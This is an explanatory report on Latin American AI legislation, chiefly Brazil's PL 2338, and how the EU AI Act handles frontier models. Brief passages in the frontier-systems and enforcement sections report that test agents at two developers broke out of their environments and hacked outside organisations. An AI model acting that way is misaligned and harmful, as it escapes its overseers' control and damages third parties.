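# Rights-based and risk-based AI laws in Latin America, and what they do about frontier systems

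## Two ways to write an AI law, and what frontier systems add

Latin American legislatures have been drafting general laws on artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2020. Peru and El Salvador have enacted theirs, while Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Argentina and Mexico have bills at various stages. Most drafters draw on two ideas about what such a law is for. One is to give people rights against those who use AI on them. The other is to rank AI systems by the harm they could do and put the heaviest duties on the most dangerous. Both ideas took shape with fairly specific systems in mind, such as software that scores a loan application or matches a face to a police file. The most capable models of 2026, nearly all built by companies outside the region, can do these jobs and many others.

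### Rights that a person can claim

A rights-based law gives people affected by AI the right to get information and an explanation, contest decisions and seek redress. How well it works depends on who holds each right, who owes the matching duty and what the holder has to do to claim the right.

If a bank in Recife uses an AI system to score a woman's loan application and then refuses her without saying why, Brazil's 2018 general data protection law (LGPD) already covers her case. Article 20 lets her request a review of a decision that is based solely on automated processing of her personal data and affects her interests, and it expressly mentions credit profiles. The bank must answer her request. She can also ask which criteria and procedures the bank applied, though it may withhold trade secrets. If the bank stalls, she can petition the national data protection authority (ANPD) or go to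 court.

No regulator has to classify the scoring system beforehand, and it makes no difference whether the bank used a simple statistical formula or the newest model. But she has to suspect that a machine scored her, know about Article 20 and find the time to press the claim. Some harms also have no obvious claimant. If a system slightly lowers the chances of every applicant from a poor district, few of them will notice, and if the harm lies in the future, nobody can claim anything yet.

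Drafters in the region nevertheless tend to start with rights, largely because of existing constitutional and treaty law. Habeas data, a remedy that lets people see and correct the records others keep on them, entered Brazil's constitution in 1988. Colombia (1991), Peru (1993) and Argentina (1994) added versions of it to their constitutions. The American Convention on Human Rights, a 1969 treaty that all seven countries have ratified, protects privacy, equality before the law and access to a court. Since a 1988 judgment against Honduras, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has also held states responsible for failing to prevent or respond to abuses by private parties. A legislature that leaves people without any remedy against a company's AI system may therefore face legal problems under the convention as well as political ones.

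Consumer codes cover more commercial activity. Brazil's 1990 code gives consumers access to the files that credit bureaus keep on them and lets associations sue on behalf of a whole group. The consumer organisation Idec used consumer law, without needing an AI statute, against ViaQuatro, the private operator of a São Paulo metro line, which had collected passengers' biometric data for advertising without their informed consent. The case ended in a fine of R$500,000, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*. Group actions like this also partly solve the problem of claimants who never notice the harm.

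Experience with AI has also favored the rights-based approach. More than 90% of the people Brazilian police arrested with the help of facial recognition were Black, the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice reports, and an algorithm that screened requests for emergency aid during the pandemic rejected many vulnerable people because of incorrect data. Lawyers in the region already know how to frame complaints about discrimination and wrongful refusal as violations of rights.

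### Tiers that a regulator supervises

A risk-based law sorts AI systems into tiers, usually by use, and imposes heavier duties on higher tiers. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces the method's popularity to Britain in the 1990s, when policy-makers thought regulation had become too heavy and wanted to focus scarce inspection time where it would do the most good. Food safety and banking supervision also use it. Drawing on the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, Fry says any such regulator must define who or what is at risk, set a tolerable level of risk, assess the risks, sort them into categories, and tie the categories to institutions and resources.

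If the loan applicant lived in Lyon instead of Recife, the EU AI Act would apply. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, so most of what the law does for her happens before she applies. According to Fry, before a company can sell a high-risk system it has developed, it must set up a process for finding and reducing risks throughout the system's life, pass a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements), register the system in an EU database and sign a declaration of conformity. If the system later changes substantially, it must go through the assessment again.

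The bank also has duties as the deployer, meaning whoever uses an AI system in its own name or for its own benefit. It must follow the instructions for use, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and suspend it if necessary. Under Article 27, it must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before it starts using the system. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) describes what this assessment includes: the process in which the deployer will use the system, the groups it may harm, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and the measures for when things go wrong.

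These duties protect the applicant without her having to do anything, even if she never learns that they exist. If the developer skipped its tests, a supervisor can act without waiting for a complaint. But a compliant system can still reject her application, and none of the duties described so far requires anyone to tell her why.

Risk assessment is also partly political. Someone must choose how much risk is tolerable and whose risk counts, and Fry argues that these choices tend to reproduce existing inequalities. Fry adds that for some AI technologies, nobody can calculate the probability or size of a bad outcome, so what regulators call risk is actually uncertainty. This objection is stronger for a new model whose abilities surprise its own developers than for a system used by a bank, which can at least count its wrongful refusals.

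### Laws that use both methods

Few laws use only one method. The AI Act is the standard example of a risk-based law, but it also gives the refused applicant in Lyon a right. The European Commission's text of *Article 86* entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the bank of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recounts how European consumer groups campaigned for this article, arguing that people cannot challenge a decision about credit or insurance without knowing how a company reached it.

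However, her right depends on the system's risk tier. Article 86 applies only to decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, and only where no other Union law already provides the right. If the bank had made the same refusal using a system outside that list, Article 86 would not have applied.

Brazil's jurists' draft, the AI bill that a commission wrote for the Senate and the Senate's president introduced in May 2023, takes the opposite course. It also has tiers, but it grants certain rights against AI systems in every tier. In *Key Themes in AI Regulation*, a study from the research association Data Privacy Brazil, Bioni, Garrote and Guedes (2023) regard the rights-based and risk-based methods as difficult to reconcile, and look for evidence of a reconciliation in the tiers. A legislature that bans a use outright has decided that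 some right is not negotiable there. A moratorium on biometric identification by the police is a weaker decision, and classifying the same use as high risk is weaker still.

The label "rights-based" or "risk-based" is thus a poor guide to what a law contains. A duty may depend on a person's claim, the risk tier of a use or, in newer rules, the capability of a model, so readers have to check each clause to see which applies.

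### Models that fit no single tier

A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and can do many tasks, including ones its developers did not design it for. A frontier system is a general-purpose model, or an agent built on one, at or near the highest capability of its time. An agent is software that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions on its own. As of late 2026, frontier systems write and run software, operate other programs and complete long tasks with little supervision. In tests that summer, agents at the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

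A law that sorts AI systems by use has trouble classifying general-purpose models. A bank's loan-scoring tool, for example, might run on a model that other customers use for translation, homework and legal research. If the law assigns a risk tier to each deployment, the bank and its supplier carry the duties for a model that they did not train and cannot fully inspect. If it assigns the tier to the model itself, every capable model is always high risk, since any of them could score a loan. Bioni and colleagues call this perhaps the greatest challenge of generative AI for regulators, because the risk-based approach judges risk in context and these models serve purposes that are not always predictable.

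Ferrigno and colleagues put the same point in terms of sets. To assess a system's legal risk, an analyst lists the scenarios in which people will deploy it, then identifies the obligations each scenario might breach and the rights it might damage. The list is short for a credit scorer. For the most powerful general-purpose models, it includes the scenarios from all the high-risk categories and others as well, so an assessment that was laborious for one use becomes open-ended.

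Some dangers also arise outside the uses a law lists. When the agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments, no bank, employer or police force was using them to make decisions about people.

A capability trigger is a rule that applies to a model because of what it can do or how much computation trained it, regardless of its use. Such a rule can place duties on the developer before anyone knows what customers will do with the model. But capability is hard to define in a statute and harder to test for, so legislators use quantities they can count instead.

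### The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal had only risk tiers. The Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the final text appeared in July 2024. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

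The tiers are the part of the Act that drafters elsewhere know best. The top tier covers prohibited practices, such as social scoring, manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The second covers high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment, law enforcement, migration and essential services, including credit. The third covers systems with transparency duties only, such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are talking to a machine, and the Act leaves all other systems alone.

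The chapter on general-purpose models has two levels of its own. All providers owe a basic set of duties, and providers of models "with systemic risk" owe more. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and able to spread at scale along the value chain. (Brazil's Senate text borrows the phrase but defines it by the effect on individual and social fundamental rights.)

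The European Commission's text of *Article 51* places a model in the upper level if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes a model has these once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

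Engineers estimate training computation roughly by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or just over 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros and says that only a handful of companies develop models in this class. The Commission's guidelines treat a lower level, 10^23 FLOP, as an indicator that a model is general-purpose, though its *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding.

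Computation is an imperfect proxy for capability. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold stops covering some models as capable as those it once covered. To address this, Article 51 has the Commission amend the threshold to keep up with the state of the art.

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* sets out the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model:

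- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, weights included, escape the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

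*Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the Commission's unit for the Act) without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), systemic risks include cyberattacks, incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, models that escape human control or manipulate people, and damage to fundamental rights. Critics say the frontier rules neglect damage to fundamental rights in practice.

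These rules do very little directly for the loan applicant. If the scoring tool runs on a general-purpose model, the model's developer must give the tool's maker the information the maker needs to meet its own duties, which may make the tool better. But neither article gives the applicant a claim against the developer, so she has to turn to the bank, under Article 86 or data protection law.

Providers can show compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to meet the duties. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Those that do not sign must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance. Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, which is a legal assumption that the provider complies. Only a harmonised European standard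 can do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act while Latin American drafters were still working from the original. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. It postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models, as *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows.

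| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Fines for providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| New bans on AI-made sexual images without consent and child abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, credit included | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
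| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

At the end of 2026, the EU can enforce its capability trigger but not yet its high-risk tier, the part that Brazilian and Chilean drafters followed most closely. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed until December 2027. It is therefore doubtful whether the applicant in Lyon can rely on Article 86 before then.

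### The Commission's powers, and a gap before release

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information and documents, require a provider to reduce a risk, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission can also conduct its own evaluation of a model if the documents are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* considers the right of access for these evaluations especially significant, because it extends to source code and a provider that refuses access faces a fine.

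These powers extend to providers outside the EU. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. So far the AI Office has preferred what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses with providers how they assess and mitigate risks, and it keeps its formal powers for when these dialogues are not enough.

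The summer's breaches may be the first such case. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said its model Claude had attacked three organisations. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and was preparing formal investigations by early December. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers the breaches, because both incidents happened during testing.

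Their doubt rests on a pre-market exemption, a clause that leaves research, testing and development before release outside an AI law. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains one, which excepts models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from development as well as from sale and use, and providers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can be well before release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that even models a company never releases to the public may fall under the Act. This broader reading better fits the purpose of a capability trigger, since a model can do harm as soon as it has the capability, but the exception is explicit and only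 the Court of Justice can settle what it covers. A legislature that copies the European definition will inherit this dispute.

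## Brazil's AI bill from 2020 to 2026: who wanted which kind of law

Brazil's Congress took up a general AI law in February 2020, more than a year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, but still has not passed one. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, approved a short bill of principles in 2021. The Senate set that bill aside and in December 2024 approved a much longer one, with rights for affected people and risk tiers for systems. This second bill, PL 2338 of 2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, "bill"), has been in the Chamber since March 2025. It is not yet law, although some papers state that it became law in 2024. *Brazil's AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, warns that the Chamber may still substantially change the bill's risk criteria, liability rules and rights.

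Much of the delay comes from disagreement about the law's purpose. Some participants wanted to protect people from systems already in use, others wanted to protect a young industry from regulation, and artists wanted to be paid. Until recently, hardly anyone in the debate focused mainly on frontier systems.

### The bill of principles

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced PL 21/2020, and the Chamber passed it under an urgent procedure on 29 September 2021, by 413 votes to 15. Luísa Canziani was the rapporteur, the legislator who writes the version of a bill that colleagues vote on. Her text listed principles such as non-discrimination, transparency and safety. It directed public authorities to intervene only where necessary and to leave detailed rules to the agencies for each sector. It also advised regulators to set priorities according to risk. The bill banned no uses, created no new rights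 for affected people and named no authority to supervise companies.

The case for such a law was reasonable in 2021. Nobody knew which applications would matter in five years, the data protection law and the consumer code already covered many of the likely harms, and a detailed statute could have locked in a view of the technology that was soon outdated. Following principles would also have cost a Brazilian start-up much less than a conformity assessment.

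Critics answered that principles without duties or penalties would change very little. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a group of more than 50 civil society and academic organisations, objected to both the content and the speed of the procedure. Legal scholars concentrated on a clause that made fault-based liability the general rule. Under it, a job applicant wrongly rejected by a company's recruitment software would have to prove that someone was negligent, although she has no access to the software and may not know who built it. Consumers would have kept the stricter rules of the consumer code, which does not cover job applicants. The critics had the better argument on this point, since the clause would have made some claims harder than they already were.

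### The jurists' draft

The Senate did not vote on PL 21/2020. In February 2022 its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of 18 jurists to write a replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. It delivered a report of more than 900 pages on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pacheco introduced the commission's draft as PL 2338 in May 2023.

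The jurists borrowed much from Europe, including the tiers, a similar list of high-risk uses and a ban on social scoring. In *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, Mendes and Kira (2023) nevertheless reject the view that Brazil was copying the EU, pointing to the rights the draft gives individuals and the administrative and judicial routes for enforcing them. Everyone who deals with an AI system would be entitled to information, and people significantly affected by one could also contest the result and ask for human intervention. Mendes and Kira call this "informational due process". The commission also put civil liability into the bill, reasoning that rights would do little for people who could not recover damages.

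They justify combining rights with risk tiers by pointing to Brazil's inequality. When police forces, employers and welfare offices adopt AI in a very unequal country, its errors fall mostly on the people with the least power to object. Mendes helped write the draft, so this is a participant's defence of it, but the explanation fits the text. Risk tiers alone would have left those people dependent on a regulator that did not yet exist.

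A year after the commission finished, Mendes and Kira acknowledged that the draft also had gaps. It had no rules for generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content), its risk classification needed more detail, and it did not specify how people would exercise their rights. The jurists had done most of their work before general-purpose models became a public issue.

### Pontes's counter-text

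In August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee on AI, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. That December another member, Marcos Pontes, who had been Jair Bolsonaro's science minister, proposed a complete alternative. He removed the chapter on the rights of affected people, the governance measures, and the algorithmic impact assessments (documented analyses of a system's effects on fundamental rights).

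This was close to the thinking behind PL 21/2020. Brazil imports most of its AI, and a senator who wants more of it built at home has reason to worry that small Brazilian developers can't handle the paperwork that established foreign companies can. People would have kept their existing right under the data protection law to have automated decisions reviewed, whatever happened to PL 2338.

But Mendes and Kira argue that impact assessments are the foundation of any risk-based approach. This objection is serious because a supervisor that receives no analysis of a system's effects has little basis for deciding whether the system is in the right tier. Pontes dropped the assessments along with the rights, which weakened both the risk-based and rights-based halves of the bill. Although the committee did not adopt his text, the text showed how much a large group of senators wanted to cut, and Gomes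 needed some of their votes.

### What the camps wanted in 2024

Gomes published a first draft in April 2024 and rewrote it several times before December. He kept the rights chapter and the impact assessments, and added rules for general-purpose and generative systems, a chapter on copyright, and the SIA, a system of regulators that the data protection authority (ANPD) would coordinate. Gomes and Pontes both belonged to Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, so party loyalty explains little about who wanted which kind of law.

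The rights groups Coalizão Direitos na Rede and Data Privacy Brazil based their demands on harm that had already happened, such as wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches. People arrested this way cannot negotiate with the police or inspect their software, and voluntary codes give them no grounds to sue. The groups therefore wanted enforceable rights, mandatory assessments with public participation, and a ban on police use of facial recognition in public spaces.

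They also wanted the law to treat the algorithms that recommend content on social media as high risk. Mendes and Kira make the best argument for this. The EU left recommendation systems off its own high-risk list because another law, the Digital Services Act, already made large platforms deal with systemic risks. Brazil had no such law, and its main platform bill, PL 2630/2020, had stalled, so copying the European list would have left out recommendation systems with no other law to cover those risks.

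The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) argued that the drafts regulated too much of the technology itself, and that most industrial AI, such as software that predicts machine breakdowns, threatens nobody's rights. It wanted duties only for dangerous uses, and feared that broad obligations, strict liability and payments for training data would leave Brazilian companies behind foreign competitors. Its case is strong for manufacturers that use AI only for quality control.

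The platforms saw ranking posts as different from refusing a loan, and worried that a regulator with power over recommendation algorithms would gain influence over what people read. Opposition senators took up this argument and said the proposed rules could lead to censorship. Their fear was understandable, although an impact assessment would have examined a platform's whole system and would not have required anyone to take down a post.

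Musicians, writers and news organisations said that developers had trained models on their work without permission or payment, and that the models now produced substitutes for it. They asked for disclosure of the works used, a right to refuse and payment for commercial use. These demands do not fit well into either a rights-based or a risk-based law, because they concern property and income and apply however safe the system is. Of all the groups' demands, these affected the developers of general-purpose models most directly.

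President Lula's government wanted both regulation and investment. In July 2024 it announced a national AI plan worth R$23 billion over four years, and it supported PL 2338 as the legal part of the same policy. In its view, a country that depends on foreign systems needs an authority that foreign companies have to answer to, and investors also benefit from knowing the rules in advance. The government favoured the ANPD as coordinator, and it too wanted rules for recommendation algorithms.

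### The bargain of December 2024

The final concessions came in the last days before the vote. To win over the opposition, Gomes took content-recommendation algorithms off the high-risk list. The Senate text also leaves the regulation of online content to separate legislation, so the ANPD could not put these algorithms back on the list through its own rules. Senators also cut worker protections, including provisions on mass layoffs and on human oversight of automated discipline and dismissal. They kept mainly an instruction to public authorities to develop guidelines on the subject. But recruitment and the management of workers stayed on the high-risk list, so employees kept the protections that apply to every high-risk use.

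| Camp | What it gained in the Senate text | What it lost or did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Rights groups | A chapter of rights; impact assessments for high-risk systems | Recommendation algorithms as high risk; the stronger worker protections; a police facial recognition ban without broad exceptions |
| Industry and platforms | A preliminary assessment (a company's own check of its system's tier) that is voluntary for most systems; no automatic strict liability for high-risk systems; recommendation algorithms off the list | Removal of the rights chapter; a law without copyright payments |
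| Artists and publishers | Disclosure of protected works used in training; a right to refuse; payment for commercial use | Little in the Senate, but no certainty that the Chamber will keep these rules |
| Federal government | A system of regulators under the ANPD | Rules for recommendation algorithms; a secure constitutional basis for the regulators |

The committee approved the text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate followed on 10 December. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) calls the Senate vote unanimous, but the news site Congresso em Foco names three senators who opposed the bill. The vote was symbolic, so the presiding senator declared the bill approved without a roll call, and opponents could have their dissent noted. "Unanimous" is therefore inaccurate, and there is no official count to show how strong the support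 was.

The rights groups did better than their list of losses suggests. Pontes's counter-text would have removed the rights chapter, but a year later the chapter was still there. They lost on issues that concerned the largest technology companies and employers, the opponents with the most resources for lobbying. The rules for general-purpose models attracted less public attention than copyright or social media, even though they concern the same companies.

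### Deputies start again

The Chamber set up a special committee on PL 2338 in May 2025. Its chair was Luísa Canziani, who had written the Chamber's bill of principles four years earlier, and its rapporteur was Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba for the centre-right Progressives. The committee held hearings through the second half of the year. Two of the Chamber's legislative consultants, Carneiro and Fernandes, prepared a summary of the 16 September session for its members.

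Under Brazil's constitution, the house where a bill began makes the final decision on the other house's amendments. PL 2338 began in the Senate, so if the Chamber amends it, senators can accept the changes or restore their own wording. Deputies who want a much lighter law therefore need senators to agree. This is why the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, later insisted on talks with the Senate before any vote.

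At the end of 2025 the prospects looked good. Baumert (2025), in *Consensus emerges on AI governance as Brazil closes the year*, described a clear three-part plan: PL 2338, a new government bill on the regulators, and Redata, which offers tax breaks for data centres. The headline also warned that results would take time, and that warning proved more accurate than the optimism.

### Why the government sent a second bill

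The government bill, PL 6237/2025, reached the Chamber in December 2025 and addresses a constitutional defect in the Senate text. Article 61 of the constitution gives the president alone the power to propose laws that create or restructure bodies of the federal executive. PL 2338 came from a senator, yet it creates the SIA and gives the ANPD many new functions. A company facing a fine could argue that the ANPD never validly received the power to impose it. Under Supreme Court precedent, the president's signature would not cure this defect.

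PL 6237 supplies the missing presidential proposal. Barbieri Advogados say that Congress must combine it with PL 2338 before or during the Chamber's vote. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital legislation, PL 6237 would make the ANPD responsible for whatever no sectoral agency supervises. Financial regulators would normally supervise a bank's loan-scoring tool, but a foreign developer that sells a general-purpose model to all sectors has no obvious sectoral supervisor, so the ANPD would presumably supervise it.

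The government's statement of reasons takes no side in the dispute over framing. It says that Congress is already examining PL 2338 and that the executive must be ready to implement whichever model Congress chooses. The bill itself is less neutral. Digital Policy Alert reports that the ANPD could issue binding rules on incident reporting and impact assessments and would publish a list of high-risk uses. The ANPD and the sectoral agencies would also define new high-risk categories, using criteria such as the effect on fundamental rights, vulnerable groups and children's development.

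Another criterion is the risk of systemic harm to cybersecurity. This is the part of the government's bill that comes closest to addressing the dangers of frontier systems, such as agents that break into outside organisations. But regulators would apply the criterion when adding uses to a list, so a system's capabilities would not trigger it.

### The missed dates of 2026

Deputies filed two more AI bills on 24 and 25 February 2026, while Ribeiro was working on his report. This was one of several signs that PL 2338 had not settled the subject. Demarest's *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives* (2026) describes the bills as covering principles for AI development and requirements for high-impact systems, the two approaches Congress had been debating since 2021.

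Motta and Ribeiro then agreed on a timetable. TozziniFreire report that Ribeiro was to present his final opinion on 19 May and the full Chamber was to vote on 27 May. Neither happened. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that on 9 June Motta told journalists there would be no vote that week either, because the report was unfinished, talks with the Senate were continuing, and other urgent bills were blocking the agenda. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* also reports that the report was unfinished and that agreement with the Senate was needed.

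By mid-July the leaders had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). TozziniFreire attributes the repeated delays to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the electoral calendar. The calendar can explain the delay after July, but in May the Chamber still had time to vote and lacked a text.

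Copyright remained one of the open questions. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) reports that government representatives and experts at a debate in August wanted the law to protect journalism and authors without holding back innovation. Everyone can accept that position because it doesn't specify how much AI developers would pay. The payment rule was still in the bill in November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) explained what it would require of developers.

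Parts of the rights-based approach have meanwhile advanced separately. In June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on consumers and AI, with provisions on transparency, human review of automated decisions, data deletion and audits against algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). A committee vote is only an early step, but it suggests that deputies who hesitate over a general law will support rights in consumer protection, which is familiar to voters.

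Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reports that PL 2338 had 37 attached bills by 1 October. The Chamber attaches bills on the same subject so that they advance together, and the rapporteur has to give an opinion on all of them. The attached bills give Ribeiro plenty of material for a compromise and give their sponsors a reason to negotiate.

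Regulators have issued AI rules without waiting for Congress. The sector rules TozziniFreire describes resemble what the Chamber had in mind in 2021. The telecommunications agency, Anatel, has made eight AI principles binding on operators. The Federal Council of Medicine has banned the use of AI systems to communicate diagnoses directly to patients, under a resolution that took effect in August 2026. The ANPD runs a regulatory sandbox in which three companies test products under its supervision, including one that works on the security of autonomous agents. These measures cover particular professions and a few volunteers, and none places duties on the developers of frontier models as such.

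### The position in December 2026

The elections have passed, and PL 2338 has not moved since July, when Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) described it as awaiting the rapporteur's opinion in the special committee. Ribeiro appears not to have published a report by early December. The bill therefore still contains the Senate's rules for general-purpose models, and nobody outside the negotiations can confidently say whether the Chamber will change them.

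In June, Ribeiro argued in Lisbon for a "living law", as PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026) reports. At a conference in Brasília on 11 November, he said that traditional legislation cannot keep pace with the technology and that the rules should include flexible mechanisms for frequent updates. Borges (2026), in *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*, also reports him saying that leaders of large AI companies are worried about losing control of their systems. That concern played little part in the 2024 debate. At the same event, Gomes, who wrote the Senate text, wanted Congress to keep debating the subject and to separate electoral disputes from the running of the country, according to Borges (2026) in *Senador Eduardo Gomes defende regulação da IA com controle humanoo*.

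Critics expect a flexible law to be a weak one. Lourenço (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, reports that Ribeiro visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip. He was also rapporteur of the Redata bill, whose tax breaks were originally estimated at R$7.2 billion between 2026 and 2028. Humberto Ribeiro, director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, told the outlet that the deputy was working to empty the AI bill of content. The rapporteur's dealings with these companies and his work on the tax bill do not show what he will write, and a flexible law could turn out stricter or looser than the Senate's.

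The "PL das Big Techs" in that headline is a different bill, PL 4675/25, on competition in digital markets. The Chamber passed it on 3 December and sent it to the Senate, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. Deputies can evidently still pass a bill that large technology companies dislike, though in that case they had a finished text from their rapporteur.

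The Chamber has little time left to vote on PL 2338 in this Congress. The annual session ends on 22 December and the legislature on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, bills from the Senate or the president carry over to the next legislature, so PL 2338 and PL 6237 will remain pending, but special committees end with the old legislature. If deputies do not vote in the next few weeks, the new Chamber will have to create another committee or send the bill straight to the floor, and it may choose another rapporteur.

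Whoever takes over will have to decide how much to leave to regulators. There is a good case for a "living law" on general-purpose models, because capabilities change faster than Congress can legislate and an authority could revise its criteria every year. This approach is riskier for the rights chapter, because a regulator that can update the details of a right can also reduce it under pressure from the companies that lobbied the Senate in 2024. People can rely on a right written into statute until Congress repeals it.

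## Brazil's Senate text: how the rights and the risk tiers fit together

The Senate text gives a few rights to everyone an AI system affects. It reserves the rights to an explanation, to contest a result and to human review for people affected by high-risk systems. The list of high-risk uses therefore determines who can demand an explanation, as well as how much a company has to document.

Several versions of the text circulate. Gomes's *Complementação de Voto* contains the complete version of 3 December 2024. The committee made its last deletions two days later, and the full Senate adjusted the wording of article 44 on 10 December. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), shows that officials attached a revised text on 19 December and sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. The committee's deletions included an article on generative AI, article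 31 in Gomes's version, so later articles may be numbered differently in different copies. The rights and the tiers come earlier, in articles 5 to 16. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) quotes article 5 as it stood in the Chamber, which differs from Gomes's version only in small points of grammar.

### Rights at every level of risk

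Article 5 covers any person or group that an AI system affects, directly or indirectly, whatever the system's tier. It grants three rights:

- information about one's interactions with AI systems, including the fact that they are automated;
- privacy and the protection of personal data;
- freedom from unlawful or abusive discrimination, and the correction of biases that cause it.

The information must be free and easy to understand, and companies must provide it in formats that include standard icons. Systems used only for cybersecurity or cyberdefence are exempt from this duty. The privacy right mostly restates the data protection law (LGPD). The right to non-discrimination adds more because a group can hold it, whereas the LGPD's right to a review depends on an individual asking about a specific decision.

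The right to information would help the refused loan applicant in Recife, who now has to guess whether a machine was involved. But the right covers "interactions", and it is unclear whether someone has interacted with a system that screens their file without contacting them. The jurists' draft avoided this doubt by requiring information about automated decisions as well as automated interactions.

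### Rights that depend on the tier

Article 6 gives people affected by a high-risk system three more rights: to ask for an explanation of its decision, recommendation or prediction, to contest any of these and request a review, and to have a human review a decision. Articles 7 and 9 require the explanation to be free and in plain language, and require whoever supplies or uses the system to tell people how to exercise their rights. Under article 11, people can enforce all of this before the competent administrative body or in court, individually or collectively.

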